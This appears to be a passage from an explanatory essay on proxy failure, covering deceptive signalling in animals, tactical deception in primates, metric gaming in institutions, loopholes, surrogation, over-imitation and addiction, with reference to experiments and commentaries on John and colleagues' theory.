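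Finally, natural selection acts on the evaluator. A female who falls for every false signal leaves fewer or weaker offspring, so later generations inherit better judgement or stop responding to that signal. Deception can still persist, however. Capuchin monkeys sometimes give a false predator alarm so that more senior monkeys run away from food, as Akst (2009) reported in *The Scientist*. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that a high rate of false signals can persist when responding to one does little harm and ignoring a true one is dangerous. If ignoring a real predator harms a monkey 99 times as much as abandoning a meal for nothing, the monkey should keep running as long as more than one call in 100 is genuine. Selection therefore limits the harm an evaluator suffers from using a proxy, but the proxy can still be wrong most of the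 time.

### The dispute over honest signals

Many evolutionary biologists presume that a signal is reliable unless there is evidence otherwise. They reason that receivers would have stopped responding to a signal that misled them, so one that has lasted must be useful. Many studies have found that animals with better displays are healthier or fitter. In *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023) likewise write that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication.

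Critics reply that a useless signal can last for other reasons. In the early 20th century the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out that a peahen who prefers short tails will have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens will reject. She does better to prefer long tails, as the others do, even if long tails no longer indicate health. McCoy and Haig compare her to Princeton University, which began to limit high grades in 2004 and gave up in 2014 because no similar university had followed. In their view, females keep the old preference and add new tests, so displays become more elaborate. Other critics, including Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó, reject Zahavi's handicap principle altogether, though they don't deny that honest signals can evolve.

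The two sides disagree mainly about timing. If evaluators adapt quickly, most signals will be reliable at any given time and deception will be temporary. But if new ways of faking a signal keep appearing, the system may never stabilise. John and colleagues note that biologists' conclusions often depend on which parts of the system they assume have stabilised.

Both sides start from assumptions that are hard to test. McCoy and Haig say that deception may often go unnoticed because animals evolve to make it undetectable, and that most known cases involve small animals that are easy to study. This is plausible, but it makes failing to find deception weak evidence against their view. Presuming honesty has the opposite problem, because it means treating every unstudied signal as reliable. The spiders suggest that a signal can keep working for the species even when many individuals fake it.

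### Selection on companies and governments

John and colleagues expect worse failures in human institutions because many of them face little selection, but they think markets partly substitute for it. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, and the calls stop producing sales, the company loses money. Its managers then have a reason to change the metric, and if they don't, the company may go bankrupt. In this way, pressure at the top of an organisation can limit failures several levels below.

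Markets do little to restrain metrics that harm someone other than the company. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, points out in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that profit is only a proxy for people's welfare. A factory can be profitable because it pollutes. Market pressure also did not stop the false accounts at Wells Fargo.

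Natural selection is not a very dependable restraint either. It can tolerate a poor proxy if a better one would be too hard to obtain. The ornithologist Richard Prum has described birds in which female preferences produced ornaments so extravagant that they may have made extinction more likely. Natural selection is also slow. Lincoln Electric could abandon its typewriter counters as soon as it discovered the typist's trick, whereas a species usually needs many generations to change a preference. Human institutions may escape the pressure of selection, but the people in charge can correct a bad proxy faster if they want to. John and colleagues' argument is a good reason to look for long-lasting failures in organisations that cannot go bankrupt or lose their funding, but it does not show that people distort proxies more often.

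### Deception and brain size in primates

The only large comparison that bears on intelligence is of deception among primates. In the 1980s the psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne asked primatologists for records of tactical deception. They defined it in *Tactical deception in primates* (1988) as using an honest act from an animal's normal repertoire in a different context to mislead familiar individuals. For example, a monkey might give an alarm call when there is no predator.

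Byrne and Nadia Corp later compared these records with brain measurements in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). According to Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004), the comparison covered 18 species from all the major branches of primates. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in learning and abstract thought, had higher rates of recorded deception. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

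Byrne and Corp corrected for how much researchers had observed each species. Any catalogue of this kind needs that correction, because researchers tend to record more deceptions in species they watch for longer. In a hypothetical case, if primatologists recorded 20 deceptions in 10,000 hours of watching chimpanzees and four in 1,000 hours of watching a species of monkey, the raw count would make chimpanzees look five times as deceptive, although the monkeys deceived each other twice as often per hour.

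Correcting for effort can't remove every bias. Whiten and Byrne described the published records as "sparse and often anecdotal". Primatologists who expect chimpanzees to be clever may also be quicker to see their behaviour as a trick. And an animal may have learned that food follows a certain call, without any idea of misleading anyone.

The link with brain size is also less certain than it first looked. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, added newer records and analysed 24 species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to care for others' young. More cooperative species had higher rates of deception, perhaps because an animal that hides its cheating can keep receiving help. After McNally and Jackson allowed for cooperation, research effort and how closely the species are related,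 the neocortex had no significant effect. With only 24 species, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, especially in the records from free-ranging animals, where the estimate was positive but very uncertain. They call their result initial support for their hypothesis, because it relies on the same kind of anecdote.

Neither study included people, so the data don't show whether the trend holds in humans. The studies also measured only one way of misleading others, and proxy failure is much broader. The catalogue would not include an embryo that floods its mother's blood with hormone, for example, or a male guppy that makes a substitute pigment.

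### Counting failures across species

Proxy failure is clearly widespread among living things and doesn't require a brain. Deliberate gaming within a single lifetime seems much less widespread. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* lists reports of tactical deception in relatively few primates and in some birds, hoofed animals, foxes and squirrels. McNally and Jackson think deliberate deception is probably very rare outside our species. This supports the claim that people are unusual in how they exploit proxies. Showing that people do so more often would require a count covering both people and simpler organisms, and nobody seems to have made one.

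Such a count would be hard to design. Male spiders gave worthless gifts in 58% of field trials, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers cheated in 4–5% of Chicago classes a year. These rates can't be used to compare how dishonest spiders and teachers are, because one is a share of gifts and the other a share of classes, the teachers faced different risks, and researchers chose to study the spiders because they were known to cheat.

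The answer would also depend on whether "more common" means more failures or a higher failure rate. Suppose an animal relies on 10 proxies and three of them mislead it, while a city government uses 1,000 metrics and 100 of them fail. The city has more failures, but its metrics fail a third as often. People have invented so many proxies that they could easily have the most failures of any species, even if each proxy were more reliable than a guppy's orange spots.

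## What human minds add

Without a count of proxy failures across species, the claim that people distort proxies more than other organisms rests mostly on psychology. People can understand what an evaluator wants and still exploit the way she asked for it. They can come to care about a number for its own sake, copy colleagues' habits without knowing their purpose, and become addicted to things that do them no good. Each of these traits supports the claim only if it makes proxies less reliable in practice and other animals have less of it.

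### Doing what someone said, not what they meant

In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, the psychologists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a landlord who asks his tenant to do some weeding. The tenant pulls out three weeds and stops. John and colleagues trace proxy failure partly to goals that are hard to observe and consequences that are hard to predict. The landlord has neither problem, because his goal is plain and the tenant understands it.

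Ullman and Bridgers argue that words never state a goal completely, so listeners have to infer it, usually without noticing. They think the people of Hanoi probably understood that the city wanted fewer rats, whether it asked for dead rats or for tails. If so, a more careful request might not have helped much, because somebody determined to misunderstand can find a new loophole in every condition the evaluator adds. Ullman and Bridgers suggest reminding the listener of what both sides already know. For example, a parent can ask "can you do your homework?" and add "you know what I mean", to rule out the answer "yes, I can".

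John and colleagues reply that they are unsure whether such cases belong in their theory. They define a proxy as something with a single scale so that they can use the mathematics of optimisation, and a sentence has no scale. But most metrics come with written rules about what counts, and people can exploit the wording of those rules. The nurses in Udaipur, for example, got around an attendance target by exploiting the meaning of "exempt day". The Hanoi rat bounty fits Ullman and Bridgers' argument less well than the tenant example does, because a bounty is an offer to buy something, so a rat farmer could take the money without pretending to misunderstand anybody.

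Children often use loopholes from about the age of five or six, according to parents surveyed in *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021). A child told to put the tablet down, for example, may put it on the table and keep watching. In an experiment, adults judged that using a loophole would get someone into less trouble than refusing outright, and children increasingly made the same distinction between the ages of four and ten.

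Some apparent loopholes are honest misunderstandings, as Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* points out, and parents can't always tell which ones. The four studies in *Learning Loopholes*, with 733 participants in the United States, give some reason to think many loopholes are deliberate. Children aged four to ten expected a loophole to get them into less trouble than disobedience. Those aged five to ten predicted that other children would use loopholes more when their goals differed from those of the person giving the order. Confusion alone would not explain this pattern.

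Loopholes could help to explain how people who are reluctant to lie for money in die-roll tasks can still game a metric, since a loophole lets them follow the literal wording of a rule. *Skirting the Sacred* reports an experiment in which 360 people again judged loopholes less harshly than refusal in a neutral setting, but judged the two equally bad when the behaviour was morally wrong. A clerk might therefore feel less comfortable exploiting the wording of a rule that protects patients than one about expenses, although the experiment measured how bad loopholes seemed, not how often people would use them with a bonus at stake.

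An animal can do something that looks very similar. In 2003 *The Guardian* described Kelly, a dolphin at a marine institute in Mississippi where trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought up from the pool. Kelly hid paper under a rock and tore off one small piece at a time, earning a fish for each. But she could have learned this because more pieces brought more fish, without any idea that her trainers wanted a clean pool. Primates that mislead rivals about food also fall short of what the tenant did, because they don't need to know what a request was for.

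Kelly's success also shows that an agent can exploit a reward without understanding the evaluator. Understanding mostly adds speed and caution. A person can often see the trick as soon as she reads the rule and guess how much of it the evaluator will tolerate, whereas an animal has to find the trick by chance. In another commentary on John and colleagues' article, Mihnea Moldoveanu adds that agents usually see more of their own task than the evaluator does and spend more time thinking about it. John and colleagues find this plausible in many cases, though not for passive agents such as embryos.

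### Treating the number as the goal

The tenant knows that three weeds are not a tidy garden, whereas in surrogation people lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this problem in *Lost in Translation* and studied it in two experiments, in which participants played managers making decisions for a firm that used measures to track its strategy. Participants were most likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy when their pay depended on that measure alone, and less likely when it depended on several measures of the same strategy.

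It's hard to prove that somebody has made this mistake, because a manager paid for a survey score has a good reason to pursue it even if she knows its faults. Choi and his colleagues therefore ran one version of their experiment without the incentive and another in which the highest score cost participants money. The tendency persisted in both. They attribute this to people replacing a hard question with an easier one without noticing. A manager who wants to know whether customers are happier, which is difficult to judge, checks whether the score went up instead. This substitution is harder to make when several measures disagree.

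The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley used chess to separate gaming from surrogation more clearly. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes his experiment, in which experienced players looked at unfinished games and bet on who would win. They saw the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left and is a reasonable guide, but ignores where the pieces stand. They did not see a chess program's score, which reflects both. In two of the games, the program's scores for the leading side were almost the same, at 4.34 and 4.36, but the material count was 4 in the first and 0 in the second, where the whole advantage came from position. A good player should bet about the same on each, so Bentley measured bias by how much more people bet on games like the first.

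The players bet on ten games for themselves, then ten for a boss, then ten for themselves again. The boss split a bonus among four players after seeing only their bets and the material counts, so players could impress him by following the count. All the players wrote their reasons for each bet, but only half knew the boss would read them.

Players whose reasons stayed private became more biased towards the material count when they worked for the boss. That was gaming, or at least a sensible response to how he judged them. But their bias didn't fall back to its earlier level when they bet for themselves again, even though it was costing them their own money. Players who could explain themselves to the boss bet much the same way in all three rounds. Everybody wrote explanations, so the writing alone can't account for the difference.

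Strategic Finance concludes that the first group had come to believe in the count. Bentley found a larger effect among people who strongly prefer to be consistent, which fits the idea that they changed their beliefs to match what they had been doing. But habit could produce the same bets as a changed belief, and the last round came soon after the one before. The players who explained their bets never became more biased, so the experiment shows how to prevent surrogation but not how to reverse it in an office that has had the same target for ten years.

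Other experiments have tested what increases or reduces surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less of it among people who had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not reduce it, which surprised the researchers. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) found more surrogation under performance pay than under fixed pay, but no difference between a controlling company culture and a flexible one. The experiment had only 80 online participants, who read a short description of a company, so it could easily have missed the effect of a culture that people work in for years.

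Managers may treat a measure as the goal even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation* found that the measure's presence was enough, and that treating it as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. If this holds outside the laboratory, removing a bonus but keeping the dashboard would leave part of the problem in place, and a gap between the measure and the goal could open even where the stakes are close to zero.

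### When an organisation or a ranking supplies the goal

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described a slower version, which he called the displacement of goals. An organisation needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes them for it. Over time, following the rules becomes an aim in itself, and officials apply a rule even where it defeats its own purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the law required five years' continuous residence and he had been away in Antarctica on an American expedition.

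Merton's account covers rules as well as numbers, and it explains why the problem would be worse in an established organisation than in an experiment. But he supported it with examples and measured nothing. The officials who turned Balchen down may have known that the result was absurd but been afraid to make an exception, which would be ordinary self-protection rather than goal displacement.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and come to want the simple version for themselves. A woman who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up walking on a sore knee to reach 10,000. Unlike the people in Choi's experiments, she can know that steps are not health and still organise her day around them. In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen contrasts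 such numbers with the scores in games. A player stops caring about the score when the game ends, but a ranking at work or school has no such ending.

One of Nguyen's examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Applicants once had to decide for themselves what they wanted from a school. After a magazine began to rank the schools, many aimed for the highest-ranked one that would take them. This is good evidence that rankings changed behaviour but weaker evidence that they changed values. If employers prefer graduates of highly ranked schools, an applicant who wants a good job should look at the ranking whatever else he cares about.

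Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases, but replies that proxies also let people act on values too complicated to measure. Neth's model can quantify the loss from using a proxy. Suppose a woman values happiness and beauty equally, can measure only happiness, and has limited resources to divide between them. With Neth's numbers, the best total she could reach is about 6.6. If she pursues happiness alone, she gets about 4.2, so she loses 2.4 by using the proxy. If the effort of learning to measure and pursue both would reduce her total by more than 2.4, she does better with the proxy.

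Neth's main argument still counts against proxies. If completely losing what a fixed proxy neglects would leave the world worse than it is now, then pushing that proxy as far as possible must eventually do harm, though the argument doesn't establish how soon. It therefore supports Nguyen's worry about people who organise their lives around a number, but gives much less reason to worry about someone who glances at a step counter.

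Replacing a goal with its proxy isn't always a loss. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that a proxy can become "a goal in its own right". People first wanted money for what it could buy, and some now want it for itself. John and colleagues respond that this tendency may be what allows people to have goals beyond survival and reproduction. A man who takes up running to lose weight and comes to love running has replaced his goal with the proxy, but few people would call this a failure.

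Other animals can also confuse tokens with goals. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a raccoon that they had taught to put coins in a box in exchange for food. Once it had to deposit two coins, it held on to them and spent minutes rubbing them together, so it lost the food. The Brelands thought that the raccoon was handling the coins as it would handle prey. Such an instinct is quite unlike a manager's theory about customer satisfaction, but the result looks the same from outside, because both put the token ahead of the goal.

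### Copying without asking why

People can also spread a trick without knowing that it is one. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared how young chimpanzees and children aged three and four copy a human adult. She showed them how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick, first poking it into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then using it through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step was useless, they mostly left it out. The children copied both steps with either box.

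Psychologists call this over-imitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues reported in 2007 that children kept copying useless steps even after learning to spot such steps and being told to skip them. Such copying is probably useful overall, because it lets a child learn to cook or make a tool long before she understands why each step matters. But it would also let a bad practice continue after the reason for it had gone. New clerks at Kerr's insurance company could learn "When in doubt, pay it out!" from their colleagues without knowing how the company counted complaints, and might keep following it if the company changed how it counted them.

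Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's 2016 computer model combined copying with selection. Laboratories that took less care published more papers, and the laboratories with the most papers produced the most successors, which inherited their methods. The share of false findings rose although no scientist in the model cheated or thought about strategy. By the definition used for the call centre, this is proxy failure without gaming, so an investigator who looked for guilty people in such a field would find hardly any.

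Over-imitation is very different from gaming a metric. Children who copy a stranger's useless step with a stick have no metric to raise, and the step takes them only a few seconds. They may not be copying blindly. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that preschool children often protested when a puppet left out the useless step, as if it had broken a rule. An employee who takes a practice for a rule might drop it as soon as a manager says it isn't one. In the best-documented scandals, people seem to have spread gaming by telling others to do it, rather than leaving them to copy it. The schedulers who reported the false dates at the veterans' hospitals said somebody had told them to enter those dates.

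The difference between species is also less clear-cut than the puzzle-box experiment suggested. Ludwig Huber and colleagues reported in 2018 that about half of the pet dogs they tested copied a pointless action by their owner, though few copied it from a stranger. People probably copy more faithfully than any other animal, but nobody seems to have tested whether those who copy most faithfully are also the ones who pass on gamed metrics.

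### Rewards inside the brain

John and colleagues also look for proxy failure within a single person. In their account of addiction, the evaluator is the part of the brain that allocates time and attention, and the agents are the brain's representations of activities, which compete for both. Dopamine is the proxy for an activity's value. It drives wanting more than enjoyment, so addicts can crave a drug they no longer like.

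In ordinary learning, dopamine signals surprise, which limits how much the brain can overvalue something. Suppose a meal is worth 10, the brain first expects 0, and each meal closes half the gap. The expected value rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and levels off at 10 as the surprise disappears. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish modelled a drug that always produces some surprise, however well the brain predicts it. If that surprise is never less than 2, the expected value rises by at least 1 with every dose and never levels off.

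Researchers can test the model's prediction on rats. A rat that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal added to it, because the food no longer comes as a surprise. If a drug always comes as a surprise, the rat should learn about the second signal too. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in 2007, and the rats learned little about the second signal, just as with food. The simplest version of the theory is therefore wrong. John and colleagues' account doesn't depend on it, since they also describe how repeated use makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The user then needs larger doses, while food, work and friends become less appealing.

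Some economists deny that addiction is a failure. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's choices reflect what he prefers. John and colleagues reply that Becker and Murphy simply assume there is no gap between behaviour and goals. John and colleagues, in turn, assume that a person has goals apart from what he does. This assumption has some support, because some people pay for treatment to stop taking a drug.

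Addiction doesn't explain well why people would distort proxies more than animals do, though, because much of the evidence on it comes from animals. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise reported that 90% of rats with unlimited access to cocaine died within 30 days. What people add is mostly the supply. People gave those rats the cocaine, and Pier Luigi Sacco, in his commentary on John and colleagues' article, stresses that companies now make and market exceptionally addictive goods on an unprecedented scale. Sales targets are also very different from cocaine. A rising score may well be rewarding, but the evidence on drugs can't show that it trains a manager's brain in the same way.

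### The same abilities working the other way

Somebody who can infer an unstated goal can also serve it. A good tenant who is asked to "do some weeding" clears the whole garden but leaves the roses, even though nobody mentioned them. This behaviour is too common to be news, and it lets organisations run on instructions that would fail if people took them literally. Ullman and Bridgers' argument therefore implies that understanding an evaluator can either widen or narrow the gap between what she asks for and what she wants, depending on whether the agent cares about what she wants. The experiments on loopholes provide little evidence of how often people do care.

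People can also agree to stop a race that harms all of them. John and colleagues apply an argument from the economist Robert Frank to newborn marsupials. If every newborn grew forearms half as strong, the same ones would reach the teats and all would save energy, but they can't make a contract. Athletes can make such agreements through organisations that ban doping. These agreements need enforcement and often fail, but other animals don't seem able to make them.

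People can turn a failed proxy to their own advantage, which John and colleagues call proxy appropriation. Aspartame, for example, makes sweetness nearly useless as a guide to energy, and people buy it for that reason. Rats like sweeteners too. In a 2007 study by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues, 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. Unlike rats, people choose sweeteners because they know the sweetness is a false signal of energy.

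Heavy use of sweeteners causes its own problems, and anyone who understands the proxy can use the trick. John and colleagues point out that fast-food companies also exploit the gap between taste and nutrition, but for profit. Knowing how a proxy fails helps the people who rely on it only if they, rather than someone selling to them, exploit the failure.

Neth suggests a more general remedy, which is to pursue the best available proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether life, the school or the hospital is improving, not an exact measurement of the goal. Most people have that sense about things they know well, but surrogation would take it away, since a manager who believes that the survey score is customer satisfaction can't notice when the two diverge.

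### Human, shared or untested

The best candidate for a specifically human source of distortion is exploiting what somebody said while knowing what they meant, if only because this usually requires language. People also invented the explicit, written metrics that they confuse with their goals. Other animals also copy, though to a different degree, and the same is probably true of holding on to a token at the expense of what it stands for. Learning from rewards is so common among animals that it gives no reason to expect more distortion in people.

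The evidence that these traits widen the gap is uneven. Surrogation has the best support because Bentley's players made worse bets after working under a metric, but no one has run a comparable experiment on another species. The research on loopholes and over-imitation includes children and, in one case, chimpanzees, but none of it involves metrics. The evidence for value capture and goal displacement consists of examples that ordinary self-interest could often explain.

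A direct test is possible, because chimpanzees and children will both work for tokens that they can exchange for food. Researchers could give them a fixed number of tokens for each object they tidy away, leave them free to scatter the objects again, and count how many chimpanzees and how many children do so. They would still need to find out whether a child who scattered the objects had understood that the researchers wanted a tidy room. Explaining the purpose beforehand to a second group of children would help with that.
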